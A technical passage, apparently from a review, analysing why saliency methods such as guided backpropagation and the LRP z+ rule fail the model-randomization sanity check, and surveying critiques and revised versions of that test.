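$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-a + 3b), \qquad S = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2$$

For $a = b = 1$ the hidden units output 1 and 2, so both are active. Let the top weights $(v_1, v_2)$ be $(1, -1)$. The gradient is the sum of each hidden unit's input weights times its top weight, which is $(2,-1) - (-1,3) = (3,-4)$. Guided backpropagation first replaces the signal −1 with zero, so only the first hidden unit contributes and the map is $(2,-1)$.

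Now change the top weights to $(2,-5)$. In the scaled columns below, the largest absolute value in each map is 1.

| Top weights | Class score | Gradient | Gradient, scaled | Guided map | Guided map, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −1 | (3, −4) | (0.75, −1) | (2, −1) | (1, −0.5) |
| (2, −5) | −8 | (9, −17) | (0.53, −1) | (4, −2) | (1, −0.5) |

The guided map doubles, but after scaling it looks the same as before. Clipping removes the negative signal, and with it the second hidden unit's entire contribution. As long as $v_1$ stays positive and $v_2$ negative, their sizes don't affect the scaled map.

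This example depends on conveniently chosen numbers. If the top weights change from $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$, clipping removes neither signal, and the guided map changes from $(1,2)$ to $(3,1)$. Clipping alone therefore cannot explain why the map of a large network stays the same when its top weights are randomized. The explanation also depends on the network having many units.

### Recovering the input image

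Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network with one layer of $N$ convolutional filters and a fully connected layer that turns their outputs into class scores. All the weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. Each filter $w_i$ looks at one small patch $y_j$ of the image at a time, and $V_{ij}$ is the top weight for filter $i$ at patch $j$. What guided backpropagation sends back to patch $j$ is then proportional to

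$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} [V_{ij}]^+\, w_i\, \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the filter is active on the patch and 0 otherwise. The top weights are independent of the filters, so with many filters the sum approaches $N$ times the product of two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^+\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbb{1}[w \cdot y_j > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

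The first average is a positive constant that is the same for every class. The second average points in the direction of the patch. This is because a filter is active only when its dot product with the patch is positive, and the active filters' components in all other directions are as often negative as positive, so they cancel. The map therefore contains a copy of each patch, and together the copies make up the image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

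The ordinary gradient uses $V$ in place of $V^+$. The average of $V$ is zero, so the map is random noise. This explains why guided backpropagation's maps are clearer than gradient maps but less informative about the class.

The argument depends on small patches. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit takes the whole image as input, so the cancellation needs far more units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, such a network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

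The deconvnet ignores whether a unit was active, so it sums over all the filters. These average to zero, and in this simple network the result is noise. Max-pooling changes this because the deconvnet's switches send the signal back only to the largest activation in each neighbourhood, which nearly always belongs to an active unit. In an experiment with a random network, adding a pooling layer turned the deconvnet's noise into a recognizable cat. The units with the largest activations are not exactly the active units, which may explain the odd textures in deconvnet images.

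Trained filters are not random, so for trained networks the paper claims only that the two methods recover part of the image. First-layer filters typically detect edges, so patches without edges tend to drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more. For the map to be the same for every class, all units in the first fully connected layer must also send back roughly the same picture. The paper supports this with similar weight histograms for two such units in VGG-16. This is weak evidence, because two units can have identical histograms with their weights in entirely different places.

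The experiments on VGG-16 are better evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, the team computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. In another test, they altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same.

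In one experiment, trained weights were loaded only up to a chosen layer, and the layers above were left random. With each additional trained convolutional layer, more of the background disappeared from the guided backpropagation map. Adding the trained fully connected layers made almost no further difference. This agrees with the corrected result of Adebayo and colleagues. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical when early layers were randomized.

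### Products of non-negative matrices

The z+ rule needs a separate explanation, because its backward step is linear once the activations are known and involves no clipping of the signal. At each layer the rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z_l^+$ whose entries are the shares that each unit hands to the units below. No share is negative, and the shares in each column add up to 1. For a network with $n$ layers the map is

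$$R^{(0)} = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, R^{(n)}$$

Randomizing the top layer changes the starting relevance $R^{(n)}$ and the last matrix, but not the activations in lower layers or the other matrices.

Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second. The second unit passes 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second. If all the relevance starts on the first unit, $(1,0)$, or all of it starts on the second, $(0,1)$, the first unit's relevance changes as follows.

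| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 | 0.002 |

Each layer shrinks the gap to 30% of its previous size, and both columns approach 4/7. After five layers, the result barely depends on which unit the relevance came from. A larger starting score would multiply both entries by the same factor, and scaling the map for display removes that factor.

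Real layers all have different matrices, and Sixt and colleagues proved a theorem that allows for this. Take a sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size that approaches a limit. Provided that no column of the limit is zero and no two of its columns are orthogonal, the product converges to a matrix of rank one:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = c\,\gamma^T$$

A rank-one matrix $c\,\gamma^T$ sends every vector $v$ to a multiple of the same vector $c$, because $\gamma^T v$ is a single number. The upper layers can therefore affect the map's scale, and its sign if that number is negative, but not its pattern. The sign did flip in some cases when the team randomized the last layer, so they compared each new map with both the original and its negative and kept the better match.

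The proof uses the fact that each column of the longer product is a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the shorter product's columns, so it lies inside the cone they span. Under the theorem's conditions, this cone narrows to a single direction as the product gets longer.

A matrix with columns $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ illustrates the excluded case. It swaps the two scores at every layer, so two opposite starting vectors never converge. Convolutions with 1 by 1 filters have a similar problem. They don't pass relevance between image positions, so the scores converge separately at each position and not across the whole image. Larger filters overlap, so relevance spreads between positions, though more slowly than in a fully connected layer.

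The theorem is about infinitely long matrix products, so it doesn't establish how close a 16-layer network comes to the limit. To measure how fast the products converge, the team multiplied random matrices with the channel counts of VGG-16. After about seven multiplications, the non-negative matrices had reduced every vector to a single direction, within the computer's numerical precision.

### Convergence in trained networks

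Sixt and colleagues then measured convergence in three trained networks: VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50, and a six-layer network for the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set. They used 200 images for each. Their measure, cosine similarity convergence, replaces the relevance at an upper layer with a random vector $v_1$ and sends it back to the lower layers, then does the same with a second random vector $v_2$. At every layer on the way down it compares the directions of the two results $r$ and $r'$:

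$$\cos(r, r') = \frac{r \cdot r'}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert r'\rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means the same direction. In the two-unit example, the similarity rises from 0 at the start to more than 0.9999 after five layers.

The similarity reached at least 0.99 for all the modified rules except DeepLIFT. The table includes PatternNet, which Kindermans and colleagues published with PatternAttribution. PatternNet sends back the estimated signal directions without multiplying them by the weights. The table also includes RectGrad, a 2019 relative of guided backpropagation that sets all but the strongest 2% of the signal to zero.

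| Method | Convergence | Basis of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with α = 1, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation | Yes, among the fastest | Theorem |
| PatternNet | Yes, among the fastest | Link to power iteration |
| PatternAttribution | Yes, more slowly | Partly empirical |
| LRP with α = 2, β = 1 | Yes | Empirical |
| LRP with α = 5, β = 4 | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 | Empirical |
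| Guided backpropagation, deconvnet, RectGrad | Yes | Image recovery, since their rules are not linear |
| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative relevance mix |
| Plain LRP | No | Equals gradient times input |

Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity for LRP with α = 1 was within one millionth of 1, so the effect does not need a very deep network.

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the team used LRP with α = 1 to explain VGG-16's score for "Persian cat" and then its score for "King Charles spaniel". With both maps scaled to the range from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of its absolute values) was 0.000371. A user would see the same map, with both animals marked, for either class. Across the full set of images, maps for the true class and a random class had a structural similarity close to 1 with the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 with the others.

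Arras and colleagues disputed the finding in 2022. In response, *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examined the z+ maps on the same kind of data, images paired with questions for the network to answer. The maps did not visibly change when they were computed for a wrong answer or when the question was different.

The problem may have stayed hidden for several reasons. Sixt and colleagues point out that it is easy to blame the network when a map looks unreasonable. The standard image collections also tend to show one object per picture, so a map that marks the object looks right for the only class anyone asks about. Finally, some uses depend little on the upper layers. For example, Böhle and colleagues applied LRP to brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, which contain little conflicting evidence and in which local features may be predictive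 by themselves.

### How DeepLIFT avoids convergence

DeepLIFT carries positive and negative relevance separately, but lets each feed into the other. If $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold a layer's positive and negative weights, its backward step for the positive part is

$$r_l^{+} = M_{>0} \odot \big(W_l^{+T}\, r_{l+1}^{+} + W_l^{-T}\, r_{l+1}^{-}\big)$$

where $M_{>0}$ selects the units whose activation lies above its reference value. Because of the second term, negative relevance that meets a negative weight becomes positive: −2 times −3 adds 6. The rule for the negative part works the same way. A change at the top of the network can therefore alter the balance between the two parts all the way down.

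To test whether this mixing was responsible, Sixt and colleagues built a version of DeepLIFT without it, in which the positive part used only $W^+$ and the negative part only $W^-$. The positive chain is then a product of non-negative matrices. In the negative chain, the product of any two successive matrices is non-negative, so the same argument applies. The altered method converged about as fast as the z+ rule, except in the first layers of ResNet-50, where numerical errors made the measurement unreliable.

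This ablation of DeepLIFT is good evidence for the mechanism, because removing one ingredient from a working method produced the predicted failure. The altered DeepLIFT still kept its negative scores, so keeping them is not enough to prevent the failure, though the z+ rule might suggest otherwise.

### Where the proof stops

The theorem covers the z+ rule and the other rules of deep Taylor decomposition. It does not cover PatternAttribution, which allows negative entries. PatternAttribution computes its signal directions by multiplying weight vectors by a covariance matrix. This resembles one step of power iteration, which finds a matrix's dominant direction by repeatedly multiplying by the matrix. All the signal directions in a layer therefore shift toward the same dominant direction. In almost every layer of VGG-16, the matrix of signal directions stretches vectors more than six times as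 much along its strongest direction as along the next.

That explains PatternNet. PatternAttribution multiplies the signal directions by the weights, entry by entry, and Sixt and colleagues found no mathematical result about such products that they could use to prove convergence. They showed instead that the strongest direction dominates more in these products than in the plain weights, and that for some layers the dominance grows from one layer to the next. They had only one set of signal directions to work with, so although PatternAttribution's failure on the networks they tested is well established, it might not fail on every network.

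LRP with a positive β also has negative entries, but a few of them are not enough to prevent convergence. The method still converges with the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converges less on VGG-16, but the maps become noisy, much like the gradient maps that LRP was meant to improve on. At least within this family, cleaner maps seem to contain less information from the upper layers.

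Other researchers had noticed that these maps barely depend on the class and tried to fix this. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used plain LRP for the fully connected layers and the α-β rule for the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the resulting maps do change with the class and when the weights are randomized. But the backward pass starts to converge as soon as it reaches the convolutional layers, so the upper layers only make regions of an otherwise fixed map brighter or darker. Sixt and Landgraf note that if the last convolutional layer has an 8 by 8 output, this adjustment happens on an 8 by 8 grid. Guided Grad-CAM is built in much the same way.

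The repair did not work on ResNet-50. The network averages over all positions just before its only fully connected layer, so the backward pass gives every position the same signal. Its last convolutional layers also work on a 7 by 7 grid, so a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix information from the whole image.

Some users of deep Taylor decomposition cited its mathematical derivation as a reason to trust the maps. The method expands each layer's relevance around a nearby "root point" that the user chooses. Sixt and Landgraf re-examined the derivation and proved that if the root points do not move when the input changes slightly, the result is essentially gradient times input. If the root points do move, the method can produce any map, depending on how they move. In a small random network, every rule Sixt and Landgraf tested also placed some root points outside the region where the expansion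 is valid. The derivation therefore gives no reason to prefer the z+ map to a different one.

### Two interpretations from 2025

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) conclude in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that LRP reacts so little to random upper layers because the bound on the size of its scores does not depend on the network's weights. They write LRP as a product of matrices whose columns add up to 1. Under the z+ rule, the scores of a map therefore add up to a value between 0 and 1 when the starting relevance is 1, however large the weights are. The corresponding bound for the gradient grows with the weights of every layer.

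A bound on the scores cannot explain why the pattern stays the same. The matrix that swaps two scores at every layer satisfies the bound, yet different starting vectors never give the same result. Researchers also scale maps before comparing them, which removes differences in size. Binder and colleagues' own measurements suggest that size matters a great deal here. They averaged maps over two separate sets of altered copies of an image and measured the distance between the averages. Without scaling, the median distance for the gradient was between 447 and 78,109 times that for the z+ rule. Scaling the averages to the same length reduced the ratio to between 2.1 and 5.1. The rank-one theorem is the better explanation because it concerns the direction of the map and predicts which changes to a rule will prevent convergence.

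The other interpretation is a defense of the maps. In this view, guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition all filter out negative values and guide information about the input back through the network using only the weights of active units, so each map shows the input information that the model uses for its decision rather than a score for each pixel. This would explain why the maps look like the image and why different methods give similar ones.

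A z+ map can show what the lower layers respond to, because the vector $c$ in the theorem depends on those layers and on the image. Experiments with partly trained versions of VGG-16 suggest the same for guided backpropagation, whose map shows less of the background as more convolutional layers receive their trained weights.

The words "for its decision" are too strong because the last layer determines how the features below it count for or against each class, and $c$ does not depend on the last layer. A map that is the same for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" may show information available to both decisions, but it cannot show which parts of that information the network used for either. Filtering can also remove the information that mattered most. In the two-unit network with top weights $(2,-5)$, the first hidden unit adds 2 to the class score and the second subtracts 10, but the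 guided map shows only the first.

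## What the randomization test can and cannot show

Guided backpropagation and the z+ rule failed the randomization test because of the mathematics of their backward steps. Other results from the test are less certain. Integrated gradients can pass or fail depending on how a researcher prepares the maps for comparison. Critics have also questioned the choice of images, the similarity scores and the order in which the layers are randomized.

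### The sign of the scores

The first objection came in June 2018 from two of the inventors of integrated gradients. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) took the cascading randomization test from the workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues and repeated it on a small convolutional network for MNIST digits. It traced the high correlations to taking absolute values and to counting pixels that score zero for every network.

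These are the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. When the other scores are absolute values, the black pixels share the bottom of the ranking in both maps. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the order of the rest is unrelated. In a large image the rank correlation is then about

$$\rho \approx \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

The score is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are, so two networks with nothing in common would score close to 1.

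When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the nonzero pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized, and stayed there. Multiplying an image by two unrelated random vectors gives two products with almost the same correlation, 0.424, so the remaining agreement comes from the pixel values. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero. The black pixels then rank between the negative and positive scores and no longer raise the correlation.

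The maps also looked different after randomization. Scores for parts of an 8 changed sign, which was visible because positive and negative scores had separate colours. The trained network's map had marked entire strokes, while the maps from randomized networks looked disjointed.

Adebayo and colleagues wrote the NeurIPS paper partly to address these concerns. The paper reports both signed and unsigned measures, and the signed correlation drops there too, so the two groups largely agree on the numbers. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy, and they agreed that researchers still had to find out how viewers interpret such maps.

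### Multiplication by the input

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Narine Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Facebook AI measured the effect of the input separately by comparing ordinary integrated gradients with a "local" version, which keeps the average gradient but leaves out the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. Both versions use the same gradients, so any difference between them comes from multiplying by that factor.

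When the layers of an Inception network were randomized in a cascade, the local map looked random from the third layer onward, while the ordinary map still showed the image. The local map's SSIM score was almost half that of the ordinary map. The rank correlation fell to about zero for both maps once the last layer was randomized. When a network was trained on shuffled MNIST labels, the ordinary map again showed the structure of the input, while the local map showed almost none of it.

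Without the factor, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing the scores both with and without it, so that a user can see how much of a map comes from the input.

The team also tested BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of sentences. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, and the token's score is the sum of those numbers' scores. Positive and negative terms tend to cancel in the sum, so the multiplication has little effect on the token's score. After randomization, both versions of integrated gradients gave scores unrelated to the original ones. The team concluded that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images, but they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Rank correlation, which they computed for both, was typically close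 to zero in either case.

A method can also pass the test while still multiplying the gradient by the input, if it compares scores across classes. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, computed gradient times input for every class. They kept a pixel's positive score only if no other class gave that pixel a higher one, and its negative score only if no other class gave it a lower one. They set all other pixels to zero. With random weights, every class is equally likely to give a pixel its highest or lowest score, so with 1,000 classes only one or two pixels in a thousand should remain nonzero. On VGG-19, the map did go almost blank when they randomized any layer.

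This map depends on the network, including its last layer. But the competition rule would produce the blank result whether or not the pixels left in a trained network's map are the ones that mattered.

### The choice of task

A network trained on MNIST should respond to the digit, because the image contains nothing else, and a random network may do so for the same reason. Their saliency maps can then look alike even if the method is perfectly faithful to both networks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021), a NeurIPS workshop paper, argues that ImageNet may have the same problem, since its photographs tend to show one centred object.

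They describe this as confounding. The task determines what the network learns, and it also determines which images the researcher uses for the maps. To separate the effect of the network, they average over several tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The original test is the case with only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks in which the correct map should differ from an outline of everything in the picture.

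For one of these tasks, they took small photographs from ten ImageNet classes and divided the classes into two groups of five. They made each new image by placing a photograph from the first group, such as an espresso, next to one from the second, such as a baboon, in random order. The correct label was the class of the first group's photograph, so the network had to learn to ignore the other one. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy on test images.

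In the example shown, the ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation gave similar results. Maps from a random network and from a network without the fine-tuning marked both photographs, while the fine-tuned network's map marked only the espresso. In a similar task with MNIST digits and added shapes, both methods marked whichever of the two, digit or shape, the network had learned to name.

The evidence consists of example maps, without measurements over many images, but it shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. This is consistent with the earlier failures, because the networks in each comparison can differ in all their layers, and guided backpropagation was already known to respond to the lower ones. For example, a network that has learned to ignore baboons may have filters that barely react to them.

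Testing the upper layers would require keeping the network fixed and comparing the maps for two classes in the same picture. In such experiments, Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed. The averaged test is also easy to pass, because a clear difference on a single task can be enough. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the many existing methods.

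### Noise and the similarity scores

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022; published at CVPR 2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues argue that noise improves a method's score on the test. At least four of the six authors helped create LRP, several versions of which do badly on the test, but their main argument is a short proof whose validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

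SSIM is a product of two factors, and only the second contains the covariance of the two maps:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + c_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + c_2}$$

If the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ cannot be negative, this factor is smallest when the covariance is zero. The first factor is never larger than 1 in absolute value, because $2\mu_A\mu_B$ is at most $\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2$. Two unrelated noise maps therefore have an expected SSIM of at most

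$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + c_2}$$

which is close to zero when the constant $c_2$ is small. A method that returned fresh noise every time, without looking at the network, would therefore get nearly the best possible score in the randomization test.

Adding noise can also improve a method's score. Suppose the maps before and after randomization each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. With $c_2 = 0.01$, the second factor is $1.01/2.01$, or about 0.50. Now add independent noise with variance 3 to both maps. The covariance is still 0.5, but each variance is 4, so the factor falls to $1.01/8.01$, or about 0.13. The maps seem far more sensitive to the weights, although the added noise does not depend on the network.

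Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps, so switching to another measure of this kind would not solve the problem. Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which helps explain why gradient maps score well.

Unlike fresh noise, the gradient gives the same map every time for the same network and image, so if the map changes after randomization, the new weights caused the change. The proof does not undermine the finding that the gradient depends on the weights. But very low similarity between the maps before and after randomization does not mean that the gradient is more faithful than a smoother method whose maps are more similar.

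### What randomizing from the top leaves in place

Binder and colleagues also question how much a faithful map should change when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to some part of an image, no upper layer can use it, so that part should score low both before and after randomization. In their example, LRP gave low scores to grass and the surface of a lake both before and after they randomized VGG-16 above layer 12.

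Skip connections make the point more clearly. In a ResNet, a skip connection copies the input of a group of layers and adds it to the group's output. Randomizing the weights in the group leaves the copy untouched. If the layers above are roughly linear, the class score splits into two parts:

$$\hat{f}(x; \theta_R) = A(x; \theta_R) + B(x)$$

Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer in the last block of a ResNet-34 and compared the network's 1,000 class scores before and after. The scores were still clearly correlated, and the LRP map for the true class barely changed. LRP can show how much of a map came through each path. The part from the skip connection, which bypasses the randomized layer, was almost the same as before. The part from the randomized layer changed strongly but contributed little. A map that changed completely would have been less faithful here, because the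 network's output had not changed completely.

This example covers one randomized layer in one kind of network. VGG-16 has no skip connections, and no skip connection bypasses the final classification layer of a ResNet, so the argument does not justify a map that stays the same when that layer is randomized.

A further theorem applies to networks without skip connections. Consider a unit with random weights that receives a set of large activations $X_L$ and a set of small ones $X_S$. Each large activation is at least $K$ times every small one. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, so each set's total contribution is also normal with mean zero, and the ratio of the two totals follows a Cauchy distribution. When the large set's total is positive, the probability that the small set contributes more is at most

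$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right)$$

This is about 3% for sets of equal size and $K = 10$, and rises to 25% if there are 100 small activations for every large one. Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore often dominate the map, whatever the random weights in the layers above it.

The theorem concerns a single unit, and its extension to full networks is based on example maps. It also provides little information about signs. A random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so a region that supported the class before randomization may count against it afterwards. Binder and colleagues note that the problem is worst when researchers compare absolute scores. Preserved activations can explain some resemblance between maps, but not why two maps would be practically identical.

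### A conflict with occlusion tests

A disagreement between two kinds of test prompted this work. Binder and colleagues computed maps for 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. In each image they selected the 30 small square regions with the highest average scores, replaced them one after another with patches from a blurred copy, and recorded how quickly the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomization test.

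The result is good evidence that guided backpropagation finds regions the network relies on. It is weaker evidence that the map explains a particular class, because a method that marks the main object for every class will still pick the right regions. Averaging the scores within each region probably also favours smooth maps over speckled ones. Binder and colleagues themselves call occlusion imperfect, partly because its results depend on how the researcher alters the images.

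A different group, Zimmermann and Loho (2026), got a similar result on VGG-16 in *Hidden Monotonicity*, which compared saliency methods on six measures of faithfulness, localization and robustness. Guided backpropagation, computed at an early layer chosen for good results, beat integrated gradients on all six. One measure, selectivity, tracks the class score as the highest-ranked parts of the image are removed, so lower is better. Guided backpropagation scored 3.28, integrated gradients 4.84, and a random ranking 3.57. Because the random ranking beat integrated gradients, selectivity alone can't settle the disagreement.

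### Two repaired tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the test, both of which are in Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations. An earlier form of the work appeared in a 2023 workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*.

To deal with noise, the smooth version adds small random disturbances to the input 50 times, averages the resulting maps separately for the trained and randomized networks, and then compares the two averages. It also randomizes the layers from the bottom up, so trained lower layers can no longer pass strong activations upward.

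On ImageNet, the averaging made the gradient methods look worse, while guided backpropagation and the z+ rule barely changed. But the largest SSIM gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise that averaging can remove therefore accounts for about a tenth of the gap. Some noise may remain after averaging, but these numbers are not evidence that noise is the main reason the methods differ.

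The efficient version does not compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$ from the share $p_i$ of pixels in each bin. It then measures how much the entropy rises when all the weights are random:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the map for the trained network and $\hat{e}$ is the map for the random one. The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more complex. If 80% of a map's pixels fall in one bin and 20% in another, the entropy is 0.50. If randomization makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.69 and $q$ is 0.39.

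The rankings changed considerably under the efficient test. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the order that Adebayo and colleagues had reported. No method ranked first on every network and data set. Hedström and colleagues included random scores as a control, and these ranked lower than under the original test, as they should. ε-LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad still sometimes ranked slightly below the random scores.

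This new ranking is no more reliable than the old one. Entropy depends on how many pixels have each score, not where they are. If the bright pixels all moved from a bird to the sky behind it, $q$ would be zero. A gradient map that already looks like noise also cannot become much more complex. Because the test randomizes all the layers together, it cannot detect that a method is insensitive to the upper ones. Guided backpropagation shows more of the background with random filters than with trained ones, which may be enough to raise its entropy.

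Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the three tests on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test's results should stay stable after a minor disturbance and change after a disruptive one. Across their 16 combinations of network, data set and group of methods, the efficient version scored highest in nine, the smooth version in seven and the original test in none. But many of the differences were small, and the highest score was 0.74. They also found that every method changed to some degree under randomization and therefore passes if the map only has to depend on the weights in some way.

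### Current use

Recent papers often use the test alongside other measures. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it in a long catalogue of metrics, as a measure of fidelity. Sarpong and Commey group sanity-check failures with problems such as sensitivity to the baseline, and trace them to the assumptions behind each method.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses the test as a basic check on a new method. The method marks the parts of an image that affect how close a network places it to another image, such as a bee to a fly. The structure in the maps disappeared after the first layer was randomized, whether randomization began at the top or the bottom of the network. This shows that the method is not only an edge detector, which is close to what the test was originally meant to check.

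*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which deals with remote sensing images, pairs the efficient test with a random logit test. The logit test calculates the SSIM between a map for the correct class and a map for another class. It needs no random weights and directly measures whether a map depends on the class, but because it uses SSIM, noise also improves the score.

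The scores are still easy to misread. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) used all three versions of the test as one of four categories of evaluation for 90 networks. Grad-CAM's scores were zero or very small, and the team concluded that these tests do not suit Grad-CAM. But in the original and smooth versions, a method that depends on the weights should score near zero. The team also counted low scores as good in the efficient test, where zero means the complexity did not change.

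### What a failure establishes

Noise lowers the similarity between maps from the trained and randomized networks, so it can make a poor method pass but cannot make a sensitive method fail. Preserved activations, skip connections and pictures with a single object can keep the maps similar and make a faithful method fail. A similarity of 0.5 may therefore come from a real defect or from something the two networks share, while a similarity of 0.3 may be largely due to noise. Ranking methods by these scores is unsound, and Binder and colleagues recommend using them only to decide whether randomization has an effect.

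Integrated gradients fails the randomization test only on the sizes of its scores. The signed scores do depend on the model's weights. The failure is a good reason to distrust a map of absolute values, especially one that resembles the photograph.

The case against the z+ rule is much stronger. The rank-one theorem does not depend on a similarity score, a particular task or random weights, and experiments on trained networks confirm its prediction. Preserved activations cannot explain the result either, because the maps for two classes are almost identical even without randomization. The evidence on guided backpropagation in trained networks is experimental, but it also includes comparisons between classes in an unchanged network. Neither method can show why a network chose one class over another, even if its map marks regions that the network needs.

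## How the saliency methods did on other tests

The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test, but a map that depends on a network's weights can still mark the wrong pixels. Researchers have tested for such errors by shifting the inputs, removing the top-ranked pixels and planting faults in networks. Been Kim of Google co-authored five of the studies below, as well as SmoothGrad and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, so those five are not fully independent.

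### Shifting and disturbing the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, built two networks that do the same computation on differently coded images. The first takes MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. The second takes the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. Its weights are the same, but its first-layer biases cancel the shift $m$:

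$$b_2 = b_1 - w^T m, \qquad w^T(x+m) + b_2 = w^T x + b_1$$

The two networks therefore have the same activations, outputs and gradients, and both reached 98.3% accuracy. The team argued that a shift that doesn't affect the network shouldn't affect the saliency map either.

The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet produced identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input failed. Suppose the first network computes $2x$ and the pixel is 1, so the output and gradient times input are both 2. After the shift, the pixel is 0 and the second network computes $2x + 2$. The output is still 2, but gradient times input is now 0.

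Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, which shifts with the images, and failed when the baseline was zero. But zero is black in the first network's inputs and white in the second's, so the two maps compare the digit with different images and should disagree.

Kindermans and colleagues replied, in effect, that no standard baseline is reliable. When they added a checkered pattern to the input instead of a constant, the black baseline failed too. They also computed a shift that made a drawing of a cat appear as the explanation for a digit. Among the methods that divide the output into contributions, only PatternAttribution was unaffected, and six of the paper's eight authors had helped design it.

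However, integrated gradients are invariant to any of these shifts if the user also adds the shift to the baseline, because $(x+m) - (x'+m) = x - x'$. The method's failure on this test therefore reflects the choice of baseline more than an error in the formula. That choice is still a problem in practice, since someone who does not know how a network's inputs were prepared cannot tell what a baseline of zero represents. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method is faithful, since guided backpropagation passed.

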